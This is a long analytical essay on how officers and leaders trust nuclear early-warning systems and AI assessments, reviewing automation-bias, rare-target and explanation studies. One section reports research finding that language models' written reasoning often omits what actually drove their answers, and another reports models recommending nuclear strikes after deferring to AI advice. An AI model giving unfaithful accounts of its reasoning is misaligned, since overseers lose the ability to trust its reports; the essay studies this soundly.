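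According to Meyer's analysis in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, a perfectly rational user would base the response to an alarm only on how often alarms are right, and the response to silence only on how often silence is right. One explanation for why people fail to do this is that a false alarm is noisy and annoying, while a miss can pass unnoticed. This explanation fits the first experiment better than the second, where the green cue was as visible as the red and students got feedback on every trial. Wiczorek and her colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so any sign of unreliability makes them check for themselves.

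Looking for themselves did not help these students much. In all four groups, they would have done better by simply obeying the cues.

### A record in which misses cannot appear

The worst alarm in the joystick experiment was right in 40 of its 72 alerts, or 56 per cent. All four of NORAD's threat assessment conferences in 1979 and early 1980 were false alarms. If officers behaved like the students, they would be slow to believe an alarm and would keep checking the sensor data even when there was no alarm. NORAD got through those two years in roughly this way. The extra checking made the students worse at the joystick task, but checking the data is the job of officers in a warning centre.

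False alarms do not seem to destroy compliance altogether. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) gave students in a simulated factory task warnings of different quality, some of which carried no information. The students adjusted only partly to these differences and kept responding to the uninformative warnings until the end of the experiment. They found these hardest to ignore when the display combined the warning with the data the students were judging. This is a reason for some caution about the fused displays and confidence-scored alerts that the Pentagon has asked companies to build.

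Strategic Air Command had two similar-looking alarms in June 1980. Officers ended the second alert in about half the time, but they still had the bomber crews start their engines again, probably more because of standing procedure than because anyone trusted the display. NORAD was also running the suspect equipment on purpose on the day of the second alarm, which gave it a good reason for doubt unrelated to psychology.

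An alarm need not damage trust just because no attack follows. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), on air traffic control, separates alarms with no justification from "nuisance" alarms, which are correct by the system's own settings but of no use to the controller. A conference about a Soviet test launch is like a nuisance alarm because the sensors had detected a real rocket, and an officer could trust them more afterwards. An officer who had seen 2,020 missiles appear because of a faulty chip would have learned that the system could report missiles that did not exist, though both events would be recorded as "no attack".

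The students who caught 95 per cent of the faults their aid missed could do so because they knew that it missed things and because the screen showed them each failure. No warning crew has had that experience with a nuclear attack, because their machines have never faced one. The machines have been right every time they gave no warning, but a machine that was switched off would have been right too, so this record doesn't show that they would detect an attack.

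The laboratory results also suggest that if engineers installed a better filter for false missile tracks, operators would probably respond faster to the remaining alarms, with good reason, since fewer would be false. Operators would probably also trust silence more, but this would be much less justified, because a filter that removes tracks cannot reduce the number of real missiles the software misses, although it might reduce the number operators miss.

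Measuring the officers' trust directly runs into the same gap. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose a score for how well a team of people and machines calibrates its trust. For a sequence of past decisions, it is

T = |G − g|

where G is the total reward the team would have earned by following the best available opinion each time, and g is the reward it did earn. A score of zero means perfectly calibrated trust. If a right assessment earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, an officer who has rejected every attack warning since 1960 without looking at the data has a T of zero. So does an officer who checked each one with care. Henrique and Santos acknowledge that their measure applies only to past decisions.

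### Looking for something that almost never comes

Long quiet periods affect attention as well as trust. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor an automated system whose reliability stayed constant for some and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing when the automation failed, which the researchers put down to complacency. The difference appeared only when people had other tasks to do at the same time. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed failures very efficiently with either kind of automation. On this evidence, complacency is less of a danger for an operator who only watches tracks than for a commander with many other tasks.

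But people searching an image themselves often overlook things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 image in 100 did.

Training does not remove the tendency to miss rare targets. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found that expert mammogram readers missed 30 per cent of cancers when cancer was as rare as in ordinary screening, but 12 per cent of the same cancers when it was common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in January 2026, cites similar findings for American airport security staff.

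In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied errors in searches for still rarer targets, using millions of trials from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

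If the Space Force's ratio of 1,200 false tracks to one real event is right, real events make up about 0.08 per cent of the tracks that American operators review, which would put them in the game's rarest category. A filter that removed 80 per cent of the false tracks would raise this to about 0.4 per cent. Operators might then overlook fewer real missiles, which is an argument for the filter. The comparison with the game is loose, because missile-warning crews have far more training than its players and can follow a track over time and compare sensors. A salvo of several hundred missiles would also be easier to notice than a faint shape in a cluttered picture. The findings apply better to a single missile, or to an attack that begins in a way crews do not expect.

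The tendency to overlook rare targets may be rational. If attacks are very rare, an officer who follows Bayes' rule will demand strong evidence before reporting one, and will miss more of them as a result. Whether that standard is too strict depends on how much harm a missed attack would do.

Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. In some experiments, people answered too quickly and caught their own mistakes when they could correct their last answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead blame wandering attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10 or 50 per cent of images. A second look would help an officer who answered hastily, but perhaps not one who is still distracted.

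The January 2026 paper also tested something close to an exercise. The experimenters scattered extra trials with known targets through a search for a rare letter, and told people afterwards how they had done. This led people to miss fewer rare targets. In a second experiment, people searched for two rare letters, and the benefit for each depended on how often it had appeared in the extra trials.

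Exercises might therefore keep crews alert to the kinds of attack that exercise writers have thought of, but less alert to other kinds. Officers who see a screen full of missiles only during exercises may also learn to assume that any such screen is an exercise. That assumption would have been right on 9 November 1979, but it would be disastrously wrong in a real attack.

### An experiment modelled on Petrov

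Nearly all the experiments so far used gauges, images or simulated drones. An American undergraduate's thesis came much closer to nuclear warning. The student gave 113 people five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators, such as "no abnormalities" or a sudden near-silence in enemy communications. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the probability that North Korea would launch and decide whether to launch a preemptive nuclear strike.

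The first four crises, in random order, served as training. After each one, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. Some saw only the indicators. Others also saw a risk assessment that the student had written but presented as the output of a language model trained on military data. One of these groups saw assessments that were roughly right all four times, while another saw three that were right and one that gave an absurdly high risk for a crisis that looked safe.

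In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the supposed AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended a strike.

| Experience in the first four crises | Launched a strike in the fifth |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI right every time | 31.4% |
| AI visibly wrong once | 9.1% |

People whose AI had a clean record were more than three times as likely to launch as people without AI. Their own estimates of the danger also rose, even though they could see all 25 indicators behind the AI's assessment. Among people who had seen the AI fail once, the launch rate was about the same as without AI, and their estimates did not rise significantly.

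The difference is large, but the sample was small. The three percentages are consistent with 11 launches among 35 people, 3 among 34 and 4 among 44, for a total of 113 participants. With those counts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the launch rate with a faultless AI is about 19 to 48 per cent. Participants were 27 on average, and 68 per cent reported no significant relevant expertise. Only 7 per cent claimed expertise in nuclear security, and 9 per cent had a military affiliation. The study had no group that got the same advice from a human expert, so some participants may have been willing to defer to any confident adviser, not just a machine.

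The experiment differed from Petrov's night in other ways. Petrov had to report whether an alarm was real, and others would then have decided what to do, whereas the participants had to decide whether to start a nuclear war. After each training crisis, they also learned whether North Korea had launched, and either outcome was possible. Real crews also find out whether each alarm was real, but every alarm has been false, so they have never seen a machine warn correctly of an attack.

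People who had seen the AI fail did better in the fifth crisis, but that crisis was the only test, and its warning was false. They might have done just as well if the failure had only made them ignore the AI, because a crew that ignores every warning will pass any test made only of false alarms. The result doesn't establish that one visible failure cures overtrust. To find out whether people had learned to judge the AI, the student would have needed another crisis in which the indicators looked harmless and the AI was right.

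The student lists reasons why real officials might follow a machine either less or more than the participants did. They might take more care when millions of lives depend on the answer, and senior decision-makers may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But stress and time pressure make checking harder. A real machine might also weigh thousands of indicators that nobody has time to read, and its users might have seen years of good results from it, while the participants had seen only four good results.

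In a second experiment, two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, replaced the participants, with ten runs for each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. When the advice had been faultless until then, GPT-3.5 launched in 90 per cent of runs and GPT-4 in 40 per cent. Both models are long out of date, so these percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The results still point to a risk in having one AI system check another, because the second system may be swayed by the first one's verdict, as the people were.

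### What crews see and what leaders see

Duty officers and the leaders they report to have very different experience of the same warning system. In the eighteen months to June 1980, American duty officers held thousands of missile display conferences, but only four threat assessment conferences brought in senior commanders, and none included the president.

The crews are like the participants who had seen the AI fail, but they have seen many more failures. A president is more like someone who joins at the fifth crisis, having missed the first four. False alarms are usually filtered out before they reach leaders, which also keeps leaders from learning how often the machine is wrong. Russia's leaders in 1995, who had to decide what a Norwegian research rocket was, are a rare exception.

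An alarm that reaches the president deserves more trust than one that has just appeared on an operator's screen, because officers have had a chance to reject it, but nobody knows how much more. None of the false alarms behind those four threat assessment conferences reached the president. With so few cases, though, the share of such alarms that would reach the president could be as high as 53 per cent (the 95 per cent upper limit).

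Leaders therefore have to base their trust on briefings, the machine's reputation and the officers who speak for it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, offer some evidence on how this might affect their judgement. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task to study automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking the evidence oneself. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to avoid its advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. Responses also depended on how competent the researchers had said the human or machine adviser was.

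A president who has had a few briefings on a warning system may well fall into the group with a little knowledge, but this is a guess because a sample of the general public contains very few people with comparable responsibilities. Horowitz and Kahn also point to earlier research in which people grew warier of algorithms as the stakes rose, and no decision has higher stakes than how to respond to a warning of nuclear attack. The effect of how a system is described is more worrying, because leaders have little else to go on. Crews, by contrast, can compare a contractor's claim that a system is highly reliable with how it performed on their last shift.

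A machine's reputation can also come from the wrong task. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that compares a running estimate of its own trustworthiness with an estimate of how much the user trusts it. When they reviewed the design, they found that the estimate of trustworthiness started from a general benchmark score instead of evidence about the current task. A leader could easily do the same by basing initial trust in a warning machine on its excellent record at detecting launches, when the question is whether a launch is the start of a war.

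McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a report for the US State Department, that too much and too little trust both raise nuclear risk. In one of their examples, an AI mistakes a loss of contact with several early-warning sensors for a likely attack, and a leader who believes it escalates. They also distinguish a person's general trust in a machine from the skill of monitoring it, which fades without practice. People who use an AI system every day for years may stop examining its results critically and notice only the most obvious failures. These claims are informed argument based on existing research and two expert workshops, not measurements. They suggest that a crew's advantage over its leaders could shrink with time.

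### False confidence or disbelief

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the group that wrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, argued against using AI in US nuclear command at a January 2025 debate at a Washington research institute. In Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, he warns that an AI early-warning system might be accurate throughout peacetime and then fail in a crisis unlike anything in its training data. By then, its good record would have led people to stop checking it. He compared this with self-driving cars, which have far more real data to learn from and have still driven into parked fire engines without warning.

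His opponent, Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official and congressional staff member, argued that every minute spent working out what is happening leaves one less for the decision. If software can recognise patterns and calculate flight paths faster, she said, the country should use it.

The two positions conflict less than the debate format implied. Most of Mineiro's examples concern what is in the air and where it is going, and crews get regular feedback on those questions, so they can adjust their trust. Scharre's argument applies to the judgment that an attack has begun, on which crews get no feedback. The argument holds without his strong claim that AI cannot cope with novelty, provided that the machine does worse in a crisis than in peacetime and its users cannot find this out beforehand.

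The thesis experiment and the work on constant reliability both support him. In the thesis experiment, four good results were enough to make people follow a bad fifth one. But a machine has to look faultless to make people trust it too much, and the American system of 1979 and 1980 did not. It was more plausible that officers who had seen many false alarms from that system would disbelieve a real one. The joystick experiment is evidence for that danger, although the students in it still followed 93 per cent of true alerts.

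Whether people trust a machine too little or too much depends partly on what it does. They come to disbelieve one that keeps sounding false alarms, because everyone can see its mistakes, but they grow overconfident in one that works silently, such as a filter that discards tracks, because its mistakes don't appear on the screen.

The risks of disbelief and of believing too readily also depend on the political situation. In a quiet year disbelief does little harm, because an alarm is almost certainly false whatever the machine's hit rate. In a crisis an alarm may well be true, so the habit of dismissing alarms becomes dangerous. But people also expect an attack then, which makes a false alarm more convincing. Crews who remember many false alarms are probably more prone to disbelief, while leaders without that experience are more prone to believe too readily. If the usual story about Zbigniew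 Brzezinski belongs to 3 June 1980, he was about to wake the president that night over missiles that the duty officers already doubted.

Better software would bring crews closer to the leaders' situation. If the new filters work as their makers hope, officers will see far fewer false alarms, and those who remember the old ones will retire. Their successors would then know the machine mainly as one they had never seen make a mistake, but its hit rate against a real attack would still be unknown.

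## Whether a fluent assessment supplies missing judgment or hides its absence

Warning software has so far given officers counts, tracks and ratings. A language model could give them a paragraph that weighs satellite data against intelligence reports, explains the odd details and ends with a verdict. No public source shows that NORAD uses one for this. But in September 2026 the Pentagon asked for alerts that would draw on classified reports as well as radar, and a company could easily deliver them as prose. To an officer, they would look like the opinion of an experienced analyst, although no analyst has experience identifying a real nuclear attack.

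### The case for the machine

Supporters of the machine can argue that no officer has a proven feel for nuclear attacks, so it only has to do better than a crew near the end of a night shift who have never seen one either. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, argues that AI can recognise patterns faster than people and analyse data more fully, and so could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis.

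Intuition also contributed less to the successes of 1979 and 1980 than one might think. Officers exposed the exercise data by comparing the display with the sensor readings. A program could make that comparison for every sensor within a second and apply the same base rate at any hour. It could also list innocent explanations that a frightened person might not think of, such as a research rocket, a falling rocket body or sunlight on high cloud, because all of these are well documented.

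Supporters can also argue that people already rely on expertise they cannot assess. Patients accept the opinions of surgeons, and drivers cross bridges designed for floods that nobody has ever recorded. Engineers have not seen such a bridge survive such a flood, but they designed it using what they know about the strength of steel and the force of water. A program might likewise base a judgment about an attack on things people understand, such as the physics of rocket plumes and the behavior of particular sensors. If each of those parts is sound, the argument goes, it is unreasonable to insist on experience of a real attack.

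### The case against it

Critics can accept nearly all of this and still object to the comparison with surgeons and engineers. Examiners and colleagues have checked the patient's surgeon, and the hospital counts deaths. Laboratories have tested the steel in the engineer's calculations by pulling it apart. Nobody has comparably tested the judgment that a nuclear war has begun. A language model learned about nuclear attack from people who had never seen a missile attack, so it can reproduce their reasoning, perhaps better than they could, but it cannot add the observation they lacked.

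Some points in Messmer's article also support the critics. There is little data from nuclear crises, so a system trained on other crises is more likely to miss or misread the signals. A neural network's decisions are hard to explain and not always repeatable, which weakens the claim that these systems stay consistent under stress. A language model's answer can change when someone rewords the question, even though the model does not get tired.

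When a person gives a clear, detailed explanation, it is decent evidence of competence, because producing one usually takes knowledge. Language models write just as fluently when they are wrong, so readers can't rely on this cue, and nothing in the text shows that it has failed. An officer who receives a bare alarm at least knows that someone still has to judge whether the attack is real, but after reading a persuasive assessment, the same officer may feel that this judgment has already been made.

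### What readers learn from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), the psychologists Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested part of this worry on ordinary readers. They asked 301 Americans to judge answers from three language models. In the first experiment, participants read a question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability that the model had assigned internally, which participants did not see.

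In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal probability was higher for the right answer about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. Readers' estimates were higher for the right answer only about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. The model therefore held useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but very little of it reached readers through the explanation.

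In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the same measure, readers scored 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", a difference that could be due to chance. The models are now several generations old, but the finding about length is about readers, who have changed less.

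Explanations can also make people more likely to accept wrong advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people (84 per cent on the reviews and 65 per cent on the logic questions), so that blindly following it would not be the best strategy. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation.

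With only the score, people and AI together did better than either did alone. Adding explanations didn't measurably help. On beer reviews, for example, accuracy was 89 per cent without them and 88 per cent with them. But on beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the average doesn't show. For the logic questions, one of the researchers had written a supporting argument for every wrong option, so there was a reasonable-sounding argument for whichever answer the AI recommended.

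The exception was book reviews, where explanations improved people's performance by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most participants could see the AI's mistakes on these reviews for themselves and learned to discount its advice. If so, explanations are safest for readers who could do the task without the AI. That includes an operator checking whether a track is a rocket, but not a commander trying to judge whether a war has begun.

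In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues tested whether hedging helps. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them look things up. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were right. For one group, half of the AI's answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".

| What participants saw | Right, on questions the AI got right | Right, on questions the AI got wrong |
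|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Hedged answers from the AI that sometimes hedged | 89.2% | 52.0% |

The unhedged AI roughly halved people's accuracy on the questions it got wrong. Hedging recovered part of the loss and did little harm when the AI was right. Overall, people got 63.9 per cent right with the AI that never hedged, 72.8 per cent with the AI that sometimes did, and 74.2 per cent with no AI. The last figure makes working without AI look better by comparison than it otherwise would, because the researchers had chosen questions on which the AI did no better than chance. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but") had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

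### Losing the "I don't know"

In a warning centre, "we don't know" is often the right answer, at least for a few minutes. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on how AI affects that willingness. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, so participants who followed it were not sensibly relying on an accurate tool.

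In one experiment, people declined to answer 44 per cent of the time without AI and 3 per cent of the time when they could ask it. In another, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of right answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent. It made little difference whether people asked for the advice or the screen displayed it automatically.

This is the closest thing to direct evidence that a fluent answer can hide missing judgment. Many participants noticed that they did not know when they worked without the AI, but they stopped noticing when they used it, even though they knew no more than before.

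When participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, with a reminder before each question, they asked for advice less often and answered more accurately. But they still declined to answer only 8 per cent of the time with AI, compared with 41 per cent without. A president facing nuclear war would have far more at stake and might be far more careful. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), in which people who consulted a faulty AI became less accurate and more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure removed the pattern.

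People can learn to discount a persuasive machine if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered science and logic questions, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation. By the fifth question, a model that had always been right persuaded 95 per cent of students to switch to its answer, compared with 61 per cent for one that had always been wrong. The researchers picked a question on which each student was unsure, and after the conversation average confidence rose from 21 to 76 per cent while accuracy fell from 51 to 47 per cent.

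Without feedback, the model's record made no reliable difference to how often it persuaded people. Across the experiments, models that were always wrong persuaded people 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for models that were always right. Jones and colleagues had instructed the model to persuade, which presumably nobody would do with a warning machine, so such a machine would probably persuade people less often. The importance of feedback is harder to dismiss, since crews have never had any on a real attack. In another experiment with feedback, participants followed the language model 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent. If leaders behaved similarly, they might give a machine's written assessment more weight than the doubts of the officer who read it to them.

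### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A careful reader could still go wrong, because an explanation need not describe how the software reached its answer. Many current models write a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. Researchers call it faithful if it shows what determined the answer. They often test this by adding a hint to the question that favours one option. If the model switches to that option and its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out what changed the answer.

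A model's written reasoning often misrepresents how it reached its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that had used a hint acknowledged it less than 20 per cent of the time. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), models sometimes keep producing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, though the reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews evidence that unfaithful reasoning also occurs outside artificial tests, and that the reasoning a model produces in private may be more faithful than the text it shows the user, which is most likely all an officer would see.

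Suppose the model classifies a set of plumes as an attack only because an intelligence report that morning predicted one within the week, but its explanation cites the number and direction of the plumes. A commander who finds the explanation convincing and then takes the report into account will count the report twice. NORAD's older assessments carried the same risk, but a leader could at least have found out that they already included intelligence.

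Whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning matters when the officer cannot confirm the facts it cites, or when those facts do not settle the question. The officer is then relying on the model's skill, and the explanation is supposed to be a sample of that skill. Faithfulness does not always matter, though. An explanation that points to facts the officer can confirm may be useful whatever produced it, just as a mathematical proof is valid however the mathematician found it.

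Developers can check in advance whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes that the reasoning should be enough to determine the answer, contain everything in the question that affected the answer, and be necessary, so that altering the reasoning alters the answer. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more self-consistent models, describes a simpler check, which is to change the factors the model called decisive and see whether the answer changes as its reasoning implies. If the model called an intelligence report decisive, for example, a warning team could remove the report from the data on an old false alarm and run the model again.

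### A test that ignores the wording

An assessment can be eloquent, sincere in tone and even correct without containing any judgment. It supplies judgment only if it depends on evidence that distinguishes an attack from anything else, so that different evidence would have produced a different assessment. Someone must also be able to check its content apart from its wording, so that a clumsily worded version would work just as well.

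A fact helps distinguish an attack from a false alarm if it is more likely in one case than in the other. If radar has detected nothing four minutes after a reported land-based launch, that doesn't help, because it is too early for radar to detect a missile. It should not make an assessment more or less confident. If radar has still detected nothing after fifteen minutes, that is strong evidence against an attack, as long as the radars are working.

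Neither condition requires experience of a real attack, so the test does not rule out machines from the start. The officers of November 1979 would have passed, because they would have had to reconsider if the sensors had registered launches, and anyone with access to the sensor data could have repeated their comparison. A model that made the same comparison would pass for the same reasons.

Passing, however, shows only that an assessment responds to what people believe distinguishes an attack. Petrov reasonably believed that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, but a model that tracked the number of missiles perfectly would be no help if a future enemy started with five.

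### The same evidence in two messages

In an invented case, one infrared satellite registered six rocket plumes rising from a foreign missile field four minutes ago. A second satellite, watching the same area, registered two. The missiles could land in the northern United States or in the Arctic Ocean. The country announced a missile exercise this week, and intelligence agencies have seen no unusual movement of its bombers or submarines. Three weeks ago, engineers updated the software that processes both satellite feeds.

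One machine turns this into a verdict:

> A limited nuclear attack on the United States is under way. Six intercontinental missiles left an operational missile field four minutes ago, on courses consistent with targets in the northern states. Infrared satellites confirm the launch and no radar contradicts it. The exercise announced this week appears to have served as cover, and the small number of missiles suggests an attempt to disable command centres before a larger strike. Confidence: 91 per cent.

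Another turns it into an inventory:

> The cause has not been established. Satellite A shows six plumes, but satellite B, with the same area in view, shows two. Radar shows nothing yet and is not expected to show anything for six minutes, whether or not missiles are coming. The possible impact area is the northern United States or the Arctic Ocean. A missile exercise was announced this week. There has been no unusual movement of bombers or submarines. Both satellite feeds pass through software updated three weeks ago. This system has never processed a real nuclear attack. The quickest check is to ask Buckley for the unprocessed picture from satellite B.

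Several statements in the verdict are defensible on their own, but the sentences that make it persuasive could have been adapted to almost any evidence. The machine could have cited total surprise if there had been no exercise, or described an all-out strike if there had been three hundred missiles. No radar could have contradicted the verdict yet, and an officer has no way to check the 91 per cent figure in the time available.

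The verdict also omits the most useful fact, which is how much more often satellite B would undercount this badly in a false alarm than in a real attack. Suppose it would do so in half of all false alarms but in only one real attack in fifty. The disagreement between the satellites then divides the odds of an attack by 25. If the machine's figure of 91 per cent did not account for that disagreement, the corrected figure is about 29 per cent.

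The inventory does better on both conditions. An officer can confirm the two plume counts and the date of the software update by telephone, and different evidence would have changed the entries. But it does better partly because it avoids the hardest question, whether a war has begun. It contains only some material for making that judgment and a suggestion about where to look next. Critics of fluent assessments would call this honest because everyone can see that the judgment is missing. A supporter of such assessments might reply that a leader who asked for an assessment still has to make it.

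That complaint is partly fair. If the missiles are real, the list may take up a minute that the verdict would have saved. The list also favours a harmless explanation, because somebody chose to include the exercise and leave out, say, last month's threats.

Readers may also trust a tidy list without checking it. According to research cited in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can raise trust even when they barely support the claim. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people opened a linked source for about a third of the questions but said they had based their answer partly on reading the sources for about two-thirds. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that sets a model's claims beside the supporting evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but how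 much they relied on it did not change significantly.

Nobody seems to have run an experiment with messages like these two. The closest is the study by Bansal and colleagues, which tested a version of the AI's explanations that varied with its confidence. When the AI was confident, it gave only the case for its recommendation, and when it was not, it also gave the case for the runner-up. People followed the uncertain recommendations less often than when they saw only one side, as the researchers had hoped, but the accuracy of the human-AI team did not improve significantly.

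### Uncertainty for a leader with minutes

A president in a hurry may still notice a statement of uncertainty. Experiments suggest that people do, but that the wording matters a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used a simulated trivia task to measure how often people relied on an answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it. They relied on it 96 per cent of the time after "I am certain it's" and 4 per cent of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The figure was 68 per cent for "I'm fairly sure" and 52 per cent for "I'm pretty sure", although most speakers would use the two phrases interchangeably.

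A leader who reacted to hedged warnings as those participants did would dismiss nearly all of them, including one of a real attack. But participants in the medical experiment still agreed with 73 per cent of the answers that began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but". Those answers were a paragraph long and cited sources, which may have led participants to overlook the opening words. The tasks differed in other ways too, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, an uncertain warning should state the uncertainty instead of a verdict, as the inventory does, rather than before one.

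A leader who is told that an assessment is doubtful still has to decide what to do about it, which is a harder problem. Steyvers and colleagues found that when the wording matched the model's internal probability, readers became better at telling when the model was likely to be wrong. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate than before, because they lacked the knowledge to improve on the model's. People in the medical experiment did better partly because they could check elsewhere. They said they had searched the internet for 34 per cent of the questions where the system answered "I'm not sure", compared with 23 per cent of those where the same system did not hedge. They spent about two minutes on each question, and a president might have a similar amount of time, but a president cannot look up whether a war has started. A statement of uncertainty is most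 useful if it comes with a check that somebody can finish in time, like the call to Buckley.

General warnings are less useful. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed 500 people either a standard disclaimer or a set of cards describing the risks of using language models for health information. The cards reduced trust moderately, by a little under half a standard deviation, but overall did not make people more confident about when to rely on the AI. People who understood AI better gained confidence, while those who disliked analytical thinking lost some.

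One such warning in the inventory is "This system has never processed a real nuclear attack." This is important, but it would be equally true of every alarm, so it can't help a leader tell one alarm from another. Leaders need to hear it in a briefing long before any alarm, when they have time to ask what follows from it. During an alarm, the assessment should use that space for the difference between six plumes and two.

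If Robert Gates remembered the night calls to Zbigniew Brzezinski correctly, one checkable fact settled the matter. Once Brzezinski heard that the other warning systems showed no launches, he needed no explanation of what that meant. Nobody knows what he would have done if he had learned from the last call that one satellite had detected six missiles and another had detected two.

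## How far tests, recorded launches and simulated attacks can stand in for real ones

Engineers cannot stage a nuclear attack to test whether a warning system would recognise it, so they have to use substitutes. They can replay recordings of past launches, run a new program silently alongside the old one, test its parts separately, simulate a mass attack, or ask a team to try to fool it. Each method reduces a different uncertainty. The false-alarm rate is much easier to estimate than the chance of detecting a real attack.

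### Old recordings and silent running

In a replay, engineers feed stored sensor data from past launches into new software and compare its classifications with what happened. The results are easy to check because none of the launches was a nuclear attack. Replays mainly reduce uncertainty about false alarms. They also recover some of the track record lost when a program is replaced, since engineers can run decades of data through the new one in days.

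At 6,500 tracks a month, the three million harmless cases needed to justify a score of 0.999999 would take 38 years to arrive. If the software takes a tenth of a second per case, it could process three million recordings in three and a half days, provided that many had been kept. The study of the American false-track filter used just over 100,000 tracks. If a program raised no false attack warnings on that many, the upper limit on its false-warning rate would be about 3 in 100,000, which still allows about two false warnings a year at the same monthly volume.

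Recordings from old satellites do not show how the software will handle data from new ones. Developers also spoil a test if they keep adjusting the software until it passes, so they need to hold some recordings back from development.

Some recordings are of real attacks, such as the Scud attacks of 1991 and Iran's more recent missile attacks. They can show whether the software reports hostile missiles and predicts where they will land. But they are poor evidence of how it would perform in an intercontinental attack that begins in peacetime.

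Silent running, which software companies often call shadow mode, gives the new program the same live data as the old system, but nobody acts on its output. This gives a better idea of how well the program works with today's sensors, including any changes in their data since it was trained. The trial should last at least a year to cover every season, because the sunlight that caused the Soviet satellite false alarm in 1983 came from an unusual alignment near an equinox. But a year without false alarms only shows that the rate is probably below three a year, and it would take 30 years without one to show that the rate is probably below one a decade.

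Engineers usually look hardest at cases where the two programs disagree, so a mistake that both make can go unnoticed. Silent running also leaves out the crew, so it can't show whether officers would trust the new program too much or too little.

### Testing the parts

A team can test the parts of a warning system separately by pointing a sensor at a known heat source, sending dummy messages down a communications line, or running a classifier on labelled tracks. These tests reduce uncertainty about whether each part works. A warning that has to pass through five parts, each of which works 99 per cent of the time, should get through about 95 per cent of the time if the parts fail independently.

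It is hard to establish that programs fail independently. One proposal for making software extremely reliable was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that this works only if the versions fail independently, and that no practical experiment could confirm this independence at the level of reliability needed. Two warning programs trained on the same simulated attacks might well miss the same real one.

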